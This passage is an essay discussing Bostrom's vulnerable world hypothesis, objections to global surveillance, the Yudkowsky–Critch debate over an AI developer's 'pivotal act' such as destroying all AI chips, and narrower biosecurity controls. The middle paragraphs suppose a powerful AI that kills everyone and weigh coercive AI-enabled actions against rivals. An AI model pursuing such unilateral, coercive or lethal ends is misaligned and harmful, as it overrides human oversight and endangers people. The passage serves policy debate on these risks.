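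*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues more broadly that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Many of the deadliest events in history were governments killing or starving their own people, and a global surveillance state would have to crush a great deal of dissent. The essay also argues that faster progress would bring protections, such as better vaccines against engineered diseases. That is a good answer for diseases, but the defenses it suggests against easily made nuclear bombs, including blast-proof buildings, are much less convincing.

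Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what counts as a threat to humanity. They fear that a dominant power would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Bostrom's argument leaves room for this. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be sufficient.

Two AI researchers had a similar argument in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expected a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone unless its makers first solved some very hard problems. If one group solved them, careless rivals would still catch up within a few years, so he thought the group would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else. His example was destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he said he didn't advocate this and only meant to show the scale of act required.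 In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) replied that even planning such an act would frighten rivals into racing and fill the group with people willing to attack others for the greater good. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many states and companies each build part of a shared defence. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Critch had good reasons not to trust a single group, but dividing the work among many would not make the defence less coercive for a country that refused to join.

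Some protection is possible without controlling everyone. Bostrom suggests starting with fields where a black ball seems most likely, above all biotechnology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs. These measures restrict thousands of people instead of billions, and a government could repeal them if they did more harm than good. They would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass and a battery, and a society that relies on them accepts that risk.
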